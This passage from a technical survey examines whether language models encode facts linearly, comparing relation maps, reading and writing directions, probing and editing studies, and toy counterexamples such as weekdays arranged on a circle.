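Suppose we want to edit s to raise guitar's score by 1 without changing trumpet's. Adding the reading direction for guitar, (0, 1, −1), raises guitar's score by 2 but also lowers trumpet's by 2. The smallest edit that does what we want is (1/3, 5/6, −1/6). Its dot product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 with the first row of W and 5/6 + 1/6 = 1 with the second. Adding this edit to s twice gives (5/3, 11/3, 2/3), where guitar scores 3.5 and trumpet still scores 3, so the map's answer changes to guitar.

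We get reading directions from the transpose of W and writing directions from its pseudoinverse. We can split any matrix into channels, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction and multiplies by a number called its singular value. Both the transpose and the pseudoinverse run the channels backwards, but the transpose multiplies by the singular value and the pseudoinverse divides by it. A token's reading and writing directions are therefore parallel if all the channels it uses have the same singular value, but in general they are not. In the example, the singular values are √6 and 1.

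So a relation map gives both kinds of direction, and the algebra shows how they differ. But the algebra guarantees only that the writing direction changes the map's output. The causality test examines empirically whether it also changes the model's output.

### Relational linearity on a subspace

Marconato and colleagues work out this view in the most detail. Write h(x) for the final hidden state after a text x, and h(x, q) for the final hidden state after the same text followed by a question q. Their example is "All roads lead to Rome" followed by "What is the written language?", to which the answer is "English". Choose a subspace Γ that contains the differences between the unembeddings of the answers we care about, and let P be the projection onto Γ, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in Γ and discards the rest. The model represents q linearly on Γ if there are a matrix A and a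 vector a such that, for every text x,

P h(x, q) = P (A h(x) + a)

For a yes-or-no question, Γ can be the line through g("yes") − g("no"), so the condition applies to one number per text. Unlike in the set-up of Hernandez and colleagues, both hidden states come from the final layer, and "every text" includes gibberish.

Their proposition on linear probing follows from combining the opening line of algebra with the softmax. If the model represents q linearly on Γ, and Γ contains all the differences between the answers' unembeddings, then a linear probe on h(x) reproduces the relative probabilities of the answers exactly. The probe's weight vector for the answer y is Aᵀg(y), and its constant is a · g(y). The relation map and the unembeddings determine the whole probe, so it needs no training.

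Valer and colleagues use trained probes to test a slightly altered form of this conclusion, but not the premise. They put the question before the sentence, as an instruction, and end the prompt with a cue such as "Truthfulness:". They caution that the results might not hold for the original formulation, in which the question follows the text and may not elicit a well-defined answer.

A second proposition connects relations to the older idea that differences between word vectors mark a concept. Let Γ_q be the set of all vectors Aᵀγ with γ in Γ, which is to say all the reading directions that the map yields for q. Suppose that the difference between two unembeddings, such as g("Rome") − g("Roma"), lies in Γ_q. Then it equals Aᵀγ for some γ in Γ, and

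(g("Rome") − g("Roma")) · h(x) = γ · (h(x, q) − a)

The left-hand side is the log odds that the text continues with "Rome" rather than "Roma". If q asks whether the text is in English or Italian, and γ is the difference between the unembeddings of those two answers, the right-hand side is the log odds of "English" over "Italian", up to a constant. The model's preference between two ordinary next words would then track its answer to an explicit question about language. The formal statement also requires Γ_q to lie within the span of the unembedding differences. However, the proposition applies only to pairs of tokens whose unembedding difference lies in Γ_q, and it doesn't show that any such pairs exist. When Γ_q is a line or a plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an exact match would be very unlikely unless training had produced it.

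Marconato and colleagues prove these implications from relational linearity to the other properties, but state no converse. For probing, a converse is easy to prove. If a linear probe reproduces the relative probabilities of the answers for every text x, then the log odds between any two answers y₁ and y₂ are an affine function of h(x). These log odds also equal h(x, q) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)). So the component of h(x, q) along each such difference is affine in h(x), which is relational linearity on the span of these differences.

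On that space, relational linearity and the linear readability of the answers are the same claim. The step from relations to concepts is therefore secure but less impressive, since the premise already contains the conclusion. For a question about tense with the answers "past", "present" and "future", the space has at most two dimensions. The claim that a map recovers all 4,096 numbers of the object's state is much stronger, but that extra strength isn't needed to derive reading directions for the three tenses.

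### When a direction can steer

The same paper also has a proposition about steering, which requires a writing direction. The example uses three yes-or-no questions about the previous sentence: whether it is in English, whether it is in Italian, and whether it contains the symbol "+". Each question has its own relation map and therefore a single reading direction, Aᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")). We want a vector v whose dot product is non-zero with the direction for English and zero with the other two.

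Such a v exists exactly when the direction for English is not a weighted sum of the other two. The condition that Marconato and colleagues state is too weak, because with several other questions it requires only that the direction for English not lie on the line of any one of them. If the direction for English were (1, 1) and the other two were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction for English would lie on neither of the other lines, but the only vector perpendicular to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. Replacing the union of the other questions' spaces with their span makes the result hold.

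The corrected proposition gives the condition under which a concept can have a writing direction that leaves a given list of other concepts undisturbed. The condition becomes harder to meet as the list grows. In a d-dimensional space, once the list includes d concepts with linearly independent reading directions, steering on any further concept disturbs at least one of them.

This result does not establish that adding v would steer a real model. In a standard transformer, the computation at later tokens uses the states of earlier tokens only from layers below the last one. If we add v to the final hidden state of a sentence and then append a question, the model computes its answer without using the edited state. The edit changes only the map's prediction of the answer, A(h(x) + v) + a. Steering the model itself requires two things that relational linearity as defined does not guarantee: the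 edit has to be at an earlier layer, and the map has to remain accurate for edited states, which may not be the hidden states of any actual text.

### All models or none

If relation maps give concept directions, those directions may be specific to one network or shared by all networks that predict text in the same way. Two networks can assign identical probabilities to every next token and still have different hidden states. In their main theorems, Marconato and colleagues establish which linear properties such networks must share.

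They start from the fact that probabilities depend only on the dot products between hidden states and unembedding differences. If no unembedding difference has a component along some direction, the network could store anything there without affecting its probabilities. After removing the parts that have no effect, they prove that two networks have the same next-token distribution if and only if an invertible linear map relates their hidden states and another relates their unembedding differences.

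Theorem 14 applies this to relations. Suppose one network represents a question linearly on Γ, and neither Γ nor the reading directions in Γ_q involve the idle parts. Then every network with the same distribution also represents the question linearly, on a corresponding subspace.

The reason is easiest to see when there are no idle parts and both networks have hidden states of the same size. Let h̃ be the hidden state of the second network, so that h = Mh̃ for some invertible matrix M. If h(x, q) = A h(x) + a, then

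h̃(x, q) = (M⁻¹AM) h̃(x) + M⁻¹a

The second network has a different matrix, but its relation is still affine. If r is a reading direction in the first network, the matching direction in the second is Mᵀr.

The condition about idle parts is necessary. In one possible network, the hidden state for a text is (p, z), and all the unembedding differences lie along the first coordinate. Appending the question moves z into the first coordinate, where it determines the answer, so the relation is linear with reading direction (0, 1). A second network could store z² instead of z for the text alone and still have z in the first coordinate after the question is appended. It would give the same probabilities as the first network everywhere, but the answer would no longer be a linear function of the text's hidden state. If z can be positive or negative, that state may not even determine the answer.

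Theorem 15 concerns parallel vectors, such as the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". Networks with the same distribution are guaranteed to agree on which steps are parallel only after projection onto the part of the unembedding space that affects the probabilities. Outside that part, steps that are parallel in one network may point in different directions in another. If two steps are parallel within that part, then for every text, the log odds for one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log odds for the other.

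Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless often see parallel steps in plots of the whole space. If networks stored large arbitrary components in the idle parts, those components would dominate the plots. Something besides the next-token distribution must therefore favour networks without them. The chosen number of dimensions may leave no idle parts, or the architecture or training algorithm may make some solutions more likely than others.

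These theorems support the case for concept directions by showing that some of them follow from how a network behaves, whatever its internal coordinates. But an "all or none" result does not establish whether the answer is all or none, and Marconato and colleagues leave the question of why linear properties emerge for future work. The theorems also assume a shared vocabulary and exactly equal distributions. Two trained models never have exactly equal distributions, and the theorems do not cover models whose distributions are merely close. They do not cover the middle layers either.

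### Inverting relation maps to find concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, put the idea to practical use. They define a concept as a relation together with an object, such as "located in country: France", and look for its direction in the hidden states of subjects such as Paris. They first estimate a relation map from derivatives, much as Hernandez and colleagues did, and then run it backwards from the object:

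v = average of W⁺(o − b), scaled to length 1

W⁺ is a pseudoinverse that keeps 192 channels. The average is over training prompts that have the given object and that the model answers correctly. The method takes the object's state from a layer before the final one (layer 21 of Llama2-7b, with the subject at layer 17) and averages it over all the tokens of the object's name to distinguish names that begin with the same token.

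To classify a new subject, they pick the object whose vector v has the largest dot product with the subject's hidden state. To change the model's answer from France to Germany, they subtract the vector for France and add the one for Germany at every layer. The edit succeeds if Germany becomes more probable than France. They compare the method with a linear support vector machine trained on the same hidden states and with averaging the hidden states of subjects that share an object. Accuracy is the share of new subjects that a method classifies correctly, and causality is the share of edits that succeed, both averaged over relations.

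| Method | Llama2-7b accuracy | Llama2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaged hidden states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The inverted map reliably outperformed the support vector machine in editing. When Chanin and colleagues pooled the test cases without weighting relations equally, it led by 13 to 17 percentage points on GPT-J in all five random splits of the data. Its advantage in classification on GPT-J was not reliable. It led in only three splits and was significantly worse in one of the other two.

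This pattern is roughly what the algebra would lead us to expect. The vector v comes from a pseudoinverse, so it is a writing direction by construction, whereas a support vector machine finds a reading direction. The editing test therefore compares a vector built for editing with one built for classifying. The surprise is that v classifies so well. In the small example, the writing directions for trumpet and guitar are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 5/6, −1/6). Used as reading directions on s = (1, 2, 1), they give trumpet 4/3 and guitar 11/6, which is the wrong way round. (Scaling both to length 1 happens to restore the right order here, but nothing guarantees it.)

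The small number of channels may be part of the explanation. In Llama2-7b, both accuracy and causality peak when the inverse keeps about 200 of the 4,096 channels. A full inverse magnifies the channels that the map uses least, which contribute almost nothing to the transpose, so discarding them makes the inverse more like the transpose. Chanin and colleagues don't try the transposed map. Because they use object states from layer 21, they have no unembedding to apply it to, although they could have trained a linear readout at that layer.

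They also could not explain why, when they built each concept's map from a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if the example had a different object but only 0.31 if it had the same one. The lower accuracy may be due to the object's state cancelling out. A map built from one subject s₁ has the offset b = F(s₁) − Ws₁. If the object's state o also comes from that prompt, then o = F(s₁) and o − b = Ws₁, so v is the subject's own hidden state sent through W and back. If the example has a different object, the difference between the two objects' states remains in o − b.

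Taking the subject's state from an earlier layer of Llama2-7b makes edits more successful but classification less accurate. Classification accuracy keeps rising up to layer 19. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the early layers have not yet added the relevant information about the subject.

These results are incomplete evidence that relation maps yield concept directions. The method assumes that each concept has a direction, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge, so its successes support the assumption for the concepts tested, but its failures are hard to interpret. They had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capital cities, because in these relations no unseen subject shares an object with a training subject. Like Hernandez and colleagues, they also don't report a systematic check that other facts about the subject stay the same.

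### What the derivation requires and what it leaves out

The argument holds only if the object can be read out linearly. At the final layer, the unembeddings provide a linear readout. But if an affine map leads into some other representation, and the network extracts the object from it by a non-linear rule, the map need not give any reading direction on the subject.

The view also covers only properties that are answers to the relation. The map for "plays the instrument" gives directions for playing the trumpet and playing the guitar, but none for being born in Illinois. A defender can reply that almost any property is the answer to some question, and Marconato and colleagues allow q to be any string, so "Is this text in French?" would give a direction for French. But each question needs its own evidence of relational linearity, because success with instruments is not evidence about birthplaces.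 For a yes-or-no question, evidence of relational linearity is the same as evidence that the property is linearly readable.

The most serious limitation is that reading directions do not show that a hidden state is a sum of features. In the small example, W sends the vector (−2, 1, 1) to zero. We could add a multiple of this vector to each subject, and the map would give exactly the same scores, even if the multiple depended on the subject in a complicated, non-linear way. In a real model, a map with 200 useful channels leaves about 3,900 dimensions of the subject's state unconstrained, and those dimensions may hold most of what the model represents about the subject. Even within the 200, the map shows how to read the instrument from the state, but not how the network built the state. Two trumpeters may have the same trumpet score even if the network did not add a shared "trumpet" vector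 to both.

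## The view that relation maps read out features the subject already carries

The algebra also runs the other way, from reading directions to a relation map. Suppose that a relation has k possible objects. For each object j, let dⱼ be a vector whose dot product with a subject's hidden state is 1 if j is the right object and 0 if it is not, and let uⱼ be a final hidden state from which the model would output j. Define

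W = u₁d₁ᵀ + u₂d₂ᵀ + … + uₖdₖᵀ

Each term measures s along one direction and returns that much of one object vector, so

Ws = (d₁ · s)u₁ + (d₂ · s)u₂ + … + (dₖ · s)uₖ

For Miles Davis, the dot product is 1 for the trumpet and 0 for every other instrument, so Ws is the trumpet vector. Every output is a weighted sum of the k object vectors, so the rank of W (the number of independent directions among its outputs) is at most k. If reading a feature also requires adding a constant cⱼ, the map needs the offset b = c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ.

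The readings don't have to be exact for the top token to be right. Suppose the readings for Davis are 0.7 for the trumpet and 0.4 for the guitar, and each object vector gives its own token a score of 10 and the other token a score of 2. Then "trumpet" scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.8 and "guitar" scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.4, so "trumpet" is still the top token.

On this view, "plays the instrument" has a linear map because the hidden state for Miles Davis already contains his instrument in readable form, along with his birthplace and much else. The map describes the subject's representation, not a special procedure that the model runs for instruments. Over a fixed list of answers, relational linearity and feature linearity are the same claim, so algebra can't show which explains the other. The case for this view therefore rests on how and when the model computes such attributes.

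### What the construction assumes

The construction assumes feature linearity in the reading sense for every object of the relation, with directions that work for all subjects. It also requires someone to choose the directions and pair them with object vectors, and this pairing can supply all the information about the relation. To build a map for capital cities, we could pair a direction for "is France" with the vector for "Paris", and a direction for "is Japan" with the vector for "Tokyo". The map would give the correct capital for both countries even if their hidden states contained no information about their capitals.

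The maps that Hernandez and colleagues estimated from eight countries also do well on the capitals of other countries. A list of yes-or-no features, one per object, can't explain this, because a map that summed one term per feature, estimated from eight countries, would have no term for a new one. The subject's state would have to contain something more systematic, such as a linear copy of the object's own vector, which one matrix could extract whatever the object is.

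Word order in the prompt gives the view some support. A transformer of this kind computes each hidden state from the tokens up to that point, so in "Miles Davis plays the", the state at "Davis" can't depend on "plays the". Worked examples earlier in the prompt could reveal the relation, but the maps do about as well on states computed from the name alone. Valer and colleagues likewise read their answers from a sentence's state, computed without the question. Hernandez and colleagues describe the early layers as filling the state for Miles Davis with facts about him, and hold that halfway through the network this state contains all the information needed to predict such a fact.

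However, a state that only identified Miles Davis would also contain the information needed, because later layers could use his identity to look up his instrument. The timing shows that the subject's state helps to determine the answer before the relation appears, but not that the state already contains the answer as a feature.

### A transformer that stores answers in its subjects

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a small transformer can store facts in the form this view requires. They consider N subjects and R relations. Each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different object, and all the relations share the same N objects.

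Their construction gives each object a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each 1 or −1. A subject's embedding is a stack of R codes, one for its answer under each relation, so it is a sum of attribute vectors that are each zero outside their own block. Embeddings also have one spare entry, which holds j in the embedding for relation number j. An attention layer adds the subject and relation embeddings, so the next part of the network receives all the subject's answers together with j.

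A small non-linear network then picks out block j. For each block ℓ it computes f = 2|j − ℓ|, which is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for any other. It replaces every entry v in the block with

max(v − f, 0) − max(−v − f, 0)

If f is 0, this returns v. If f is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because v is always 1 or −1. Adding up the blocks therefore gives the code for the right answer. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction needs 6 × 16 × 12 + 1 = 1,153 dimensions.

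The network as a whole is non-linear, but for a fixed relation it copies one block of the subject's embedding, which is a linear map. In this network, the map has rank at most 72, although there are 4,096 objects. It also works for a subject whose object no other subject shares, because it copies a code and does not have to recognise particular objects.

Networks trained by gradient descent had the same general structure, and with 16 relations they needed only 128 dimensions to memorise all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation on some of the subjects and tested it on the rest. The maps were almost perfect whenever the network had enough dimensions. The network had memorised facts about all the subjects, so the test measured only whether the map generalised to subjects it was not fitted on. Every relation in this setting has one subject per object, as "father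 of" nearly does, so one-to-one relations are not inherently hard to read linearly.

They repeated the training with subject embeddings frozen at random values. With 512 dimensions, these networks also memorised all 16 relations, but linear maps from the embeddings performed at chance. A network can therefore memorise every fact without encoding the answers linearly in its subject embeddings.

They also tested the mechanism by editing subjects, using a fitted map's pseudoinverse to change the answer for one relation. They then checked that the network produced the new answer and that its answers for the other relations stayed the same. A score combining the two checks was high in all networks with sufficient capacity.

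In another test, they invented new facts, used the fitted maps to write them into new subject embeddings, and kept the rest of the network frozen. The network answered a substantial share of questions about these facts correctly, so its non-linear part had learned to select an answer from whatever the embedding contained rather than memorising the original facts.

The errors of networks with too few dimensions are also consistent with this view. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and in 84% of the errors the network gave the correct answer for the same subject but a different relation. Random wrong answers would do this 0.37% of the time. A network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy did it in 39% of its errors.

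### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same linear structure in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used the language model Claude to compile facts covering 42 relations about people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. For each relation, they trained an affine map of rank at most 512 from the subject's hidden state to the unembedding of the first token of the true object. They trained each map on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest, ranking its output against every token in the vocabulary.

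The table gives averages over the five models. Accuracy is how often the right token ranked first. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives partial credit for lower ranks, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

| Subjects | Number | Accuracy, best layer | MRR, best layer | MRR, input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
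| Buildings | 1,662 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Films | 442 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The accuracies are far above chance, and Ravfogel and colleagues report that they are also higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. They repeated the analysis on three of the models with T-REx, a human-curated set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, keeping only facts that each model answered correctly. Accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.55, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for guessing the most common answer.

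Much of the signal is present before the first layer, where the model has only the tokens of the name. A person's name is a good clue to their gender and language, and a probe can use that clue without reading any stored fact about the person. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 for people is better evidence that the model adds facts to the subject's state through the layers. The rank limit is weak evidence of how compact the features are. For films and programming languages, there are fewer than 512 training subjects, so the limit has no effect.

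Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational. They didn't edit a stored answer in Llama or Qwen and check whether the model's output changed to match.

### Using one relation's map on another relation

If the subject's state holds features that are useful for answering many questions, a map made for one relation should also work for another relation that depends on the same feature. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true object, not with the model's own answer.

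Across the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, most maps worked best on their own relation, though several scored above 0.7 on another. Some of this transfer had little to do with meaning. For instance, the map for a word's first letter did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

The original relations have little in common, so Christ and colleagues assembled a set of 79 with deliberate overlaps. Maps now transferred within groups of overlapping relations but hardly at all between groups. One group, for example, includes the map from landmarks to their countries and the map from languages to the countries where they are the main language. Another contains the antonyms of nouns and of adjectives. Christ and colleagues conclude that a relation map mainly extracts some broad property, such as "country of X", and does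 not capture the particular relation between the subject and the object.

The gender results show both the strengths and the weaknesses of this evidence. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, each scoring about 0.65 on the others' subjects. The occupation map even scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. But there are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Christ and colleagues had also expected all their gender relations to form one group, but they formed two, one for roles like occupations and one for the names of people like actors and athletes. The relations they had grouped under "age" did not transfer to one another at all, so relations that we describe as sharing a property need not share a direction in the model.

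In another group of relations, the map only has to copy part of the subject's name, such as the mathematician's name in the name of a theorem. Its success on these relations shows that the subject's state contains the answer, but only because the subject's name contains it.

Christ and colleagues also found that collections of maps are highly compressible. They replaced 47 separate matrices for GPT-J, which have about 788 million entries in total, with a single network of fewer than a million parameters. The network reduces the subject, the relation and the object to short lists of numbers and combines them through a small three-way array of weights. It can keep at most 100 numbers about each subject, and all 47 relations share them. Networks of this kind still outperformed both derivative-based maps, which had a mean faithfulness of 0.41, and low-rank matrices trained separately for each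 relation.

This comparison supports the idea that a subject's state holds a modest number of reusable features, but less strongly than it first appears to. The compression scores are for facts the networks were trained on, whereas each derivative-based map used eight examples. On unseen facts, the compressed network did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer for 34 of the 47 relations. On the extended dataset, its mean score on unseen facts was 0.42, against 0.30 for guessing the most common answer. The compression result comes from the original 47 relations, which share few properties, so shared properties can't fully explain it. Christ and colleagues infer that the maps must also share some other structure.

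They then asked whether a network trained on some relations could produce a map for an unseen relation from only a vector for that relation. On 15 of 20 unseen relations, it did better than always guessing the most common answer, and on 12 it did better than the derivative method. But it succeeded only where a training relation was similar enough that its map would have worked just as well. This fits the idea that the maps extract properties, since the network can reuse a "country" map but can't derive a map for an unfamiliar property.

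The results for arithmetic were different. Christ and colleagues trained the network on some of 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", then used it to generate maps for the rest. These maps had an average accuracy of 0.96. The hidden state for 13 probably doesn't contain a separate feature for every number that can be reached by adding to it. A more natural explanation is that the state represents the quantity 13 and each map changes it by a different amount. If so, the map still uses a feature the subject already carries, but it computes the answer from that feature with an operation specific to the relation.

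### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

The view makes a testable prediction: a relation should have a faithful map when its answers are already prominent in the subject's state, and we should be able to measure that prominence without mentioning the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with their entity lens. It uses derivatives in the same way as a relation map, but takes them under the neutral prompt "… is known for", with reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries if the subject is a country. It drops the constant term, so the simpler version of the lens is

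lens(s) = average of Jᵢs

The main version replaces s with s − sᵢ, the difference between the subject and a reference subject. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), a different work, gives the name "Entity Lens" to a separate method, which finds multi-token names for hidden states.

The lens ranks the whole vocabulary for each subject. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues record where the model's own answer falls in this ranking and take the median over subjects. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank is about 7 for a country's capital, and the relation map is 88% faithful. For a company's chief executive, the median rank is around 32,000, and the map is 5% faithful. Over 28 relations, the rank correlation between lens score and faithfulness is 0.74. It stays between 0.70 and 0.80 when they leave out any one type of subject, and it rises slightly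 when they control for the number of subjects per object and how common the answer tokens are.

As an independent check, they had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often it mentioned the true object. It named a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11%. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the true object in its top five.

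They also showed that the lens's output depends on which features the subject shares with the reference subjects. When they applied the main version to French speakers using eight references who did not speak French, the median rank of the token "French" was 47. With eight French-speaking references, the median rank worsened to 665. Subtracting references that share a feature with the subject appears to remove that feature, as expected if the feature is an additive component of the state. The simpler lens, which subtracts nothing, did not push the token down the ranking.

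In other models the correlation is lower, and another predictor is sometimes better. The logit lens in the table below applies the model's unembeddings directly to the subject's state, without using derivatives.

| Model | Entity lens, main | Entity lens, simpler | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
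| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The logit lens doesn't use the relation either, so its success in Qwen3 8B is a problem for the entity lens as a tool but not for the wider view. A more serious worry is that the results depend on the wording of the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of only 0.34, and adding a line break at the start raised it to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues tried eight variants because the first result was low, and the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. They say the line break avoids abnormally large hidden states at the first position, and they used it in four of the seven models.

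Some relations also break the pattern. In OLMo-3-7B, relation maps for the birth years of US presidents are 74% faithful, yet the lens typically ranks the right answer around 27,500th. The sample is only 19 presidents, but the gap is large. Presidents aren't known for their birth years, and the lens measures only what the model would mention about a subject unprompted, while the subject's state may encode other properties well.

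Even a perfect correlation would not establish causation, because facts that are common in the training data may become both prominent and linearly readable without either property causing the other. In OLMo-3-7B, the number of training documents that mention a relation's objects correlates with faithfulness at 0.57.

### Exchanging the parts of relation maps

Rohweder and colleagues went beyond correlation by taking relation maps apart and recombining them. A relation map is the sum of a subject term, βWs, and a constant, b. If W mainly reads out features the subject already carries, we should be able to replace it with another relation's W, or with the entity lens, and still get the right answer as long as we keep b.

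The experiment used two pairs of relations that share subjects. One pair is the capital and the largest city of 22 countries where these differ, such as Australia. The other is the sport and the playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how many subjects the recombined map got right, judged by the first token of the true object.

| Constant from | Own subject term | Paired relation's subject term | Entity lens | Constant alone |
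|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for capitals, the subject term for largest cities produced as many capitals as the original subject term. Substituting the lens output worked well for athletes but poorly for countries, where it lost about half the answers. A subject term from a prompt about currencies did about as well as the lens, producing 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. Using the lens output for the wrong subject lowered the scores to the level of the constant alone or below, so the subject term supplies information about the particular country or athlete.

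If the subject term for Australia raises the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, a constant that favours the tokens of capital cities in general could put Canberra ahead, even though the same constant does not produce the name of a capital when used alone.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, had already found components in Pythia-2.8b that would produce this pattern. They measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, adds directly to the score of each possible answer. Some heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of the same attributes whatever the relation. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads read mainly from the words for the relation and raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, by amounts that hardly depend on the subject.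 The non-linear layers at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of the relation's possible answers as a group. The correct answer scores highest because it gets contributions from both the subject heads and the components that respond to the relation.

This mechanism is close to a shared subject term plus a constant for each relation, but Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads that read from both the subject and the relation and favour the correct answer. Their preliminary results suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

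### How much work is left for the relation

An obvious reply to the recombination experiment is that the constant belongs to the relation. Without it, nothing would distinguish the map for capitals from the map for largest cities. So the experiment locates the relations' contribution in the constant rather than the matrix, at least for these four cases, but doesn't show that relations are dispensable.

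That can't work for every relation. Suppose that one person was born in France and died in Germany, and that another was born in Germany and died in France. Let A₁ be the amount by which the shared subject term favours "France" over "Germany" for the first person, and A₂ the amount for the second. Let B be the amount by which the constant for "country of birth" favours France, and D the amount for "country of death". To get all four answers right, we need

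A₁ + B > 0, A₁ + D < 0, A₂ + B < 0, A₂ + D > 0

The first two conditions require B to be greater than D, and the last two require D to be greater than B, so no constants can satisfy them all. Giving each relation its own matrix removes this contradiction, because one matrix can read out the birthplace and the other the place of death.

"The subject already carries the answer" can mean that the matrix W is much the same for every relation, as the recombination results suggest, or that each relation's W reads a different part of the state. Ravfogel and colleagues prove two theorems for one-layer transformers, one for each case. When no two relations share an object, adding a relation vector to a subject vector is enough, and their construction needs no selecting network. When the relations share objects, their construction stores the answers in separate blocks and uses the relation to select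 one, so different relations have different matrices.

The relations in the recombination experiment can't show how far the shared version extends. Sports and positions have no answers in common, and no city is the capital of one country and the largest city of another, so a conflict like the one between birth and death can't arise. Rohweder and colleagues say that "father of" and "mother of" would have been the strongest test, but the original maps for those relations almost never gave the right answer, so there was nothing to reproduce. They also chose β = 3 partly from earlier results on some of the same subjects.

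Morphological relations are some evidence against this view. The entity lens excludes relations between words, because it makes little sense to ask what a verb is known for, but Xia and Kalita found that for these relations the matrix did nearly as well without the constant. "Children" may be a less separable part of the state for "child" than France is of the state for the Eiffel Tower. If so, the matrix for plurals helps turn the singular into the plural, as well as reading out what the state already contains.

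## The view that neither claim implies the other

Feature linearity concerns what one hidden state stores, meaning which properties we can read, change or add using vectors. Relational linearity concerns how one hidden state follows from another. The third view holds that establishing either claim leaves the other open. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) open *Arithmetic in the Wild* with the more general question of whether structure in representations implies structure in computation. Three small examples suggest that it does not, and the implication fails at a different point in each.

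### A linear relation on a property with no direction

Let four entities have the hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the property be the sign of xy, which is positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for the other two. The relation (x, y) → (−x, y) is linear and maps each entity to one with the opposite sign.

Yet no direction separates the positive entities from the negative ones. Suppose that w · h + c were positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for the other two. The vectors in each pair cancel, so each pair's scores add up to 2c. Then 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. An affine change of coordinates would not help, because a linear readout in the new coordinates is an affine readout in the old ones.

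A slightly richer probe can read the property. Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if a family of probes has a limited number of parameters and remains the same family under every affine change of coordinates, it must consist of the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 case, and the degree-2 family includes the product xy.

The example therefore lacks feature linearity in the reading sense. Whether it has feature linearity in the writing sense depends on the definition. With y fixed, the step that flips the property is (−2, 0) from (1, 1) but (2, 0) from (−1, −1). No single vector makes both steps, but each step is a negative multiple of the other. The formal definition of a concept direction in Sonthalia and colleagues allows negative multiples, so the property has a direction in their sense even though no linear probe can read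 it. Park and colleagues require positive multiples, so the property has no direction under their definition.

Feature linearity still holds in the additive sense, since every state is x(1, 0) + y(0, 1), and x and y are linear features. The example shows only that a linear relation can act reliably on a property that is not a linear feature.

### Weekdays on a circle

Place the seven days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. "Next day" rotates each point by about 51.4 degrees, and a rotation is a linear map:

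(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

Each day also has a reading direction, which is its own vector. Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.62 with Sunday's and Tuesday's vectors, and less than 0 with the others, so a cut-off of 0.8 picks out Monday.

But the weekday as a whole is not a position along a single direction. Suppose that w · h gave the position in the week and that "one day later" always increased it by the same amount. Seven steps return to the starting day, so the seven equal increases sum to zero. Each increase must then be zero, which would give every day the same position. The same argument rules out a single writing vector for "one day later". The example is therefore a counterexample to the claims that the feature is one-dimensional and that a change of concept is always the same step. It doesn't rule out the reading of individual days, or Olah's broader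 sense of linearity, in which a feature may have several dimensions as long as it adds and scales.

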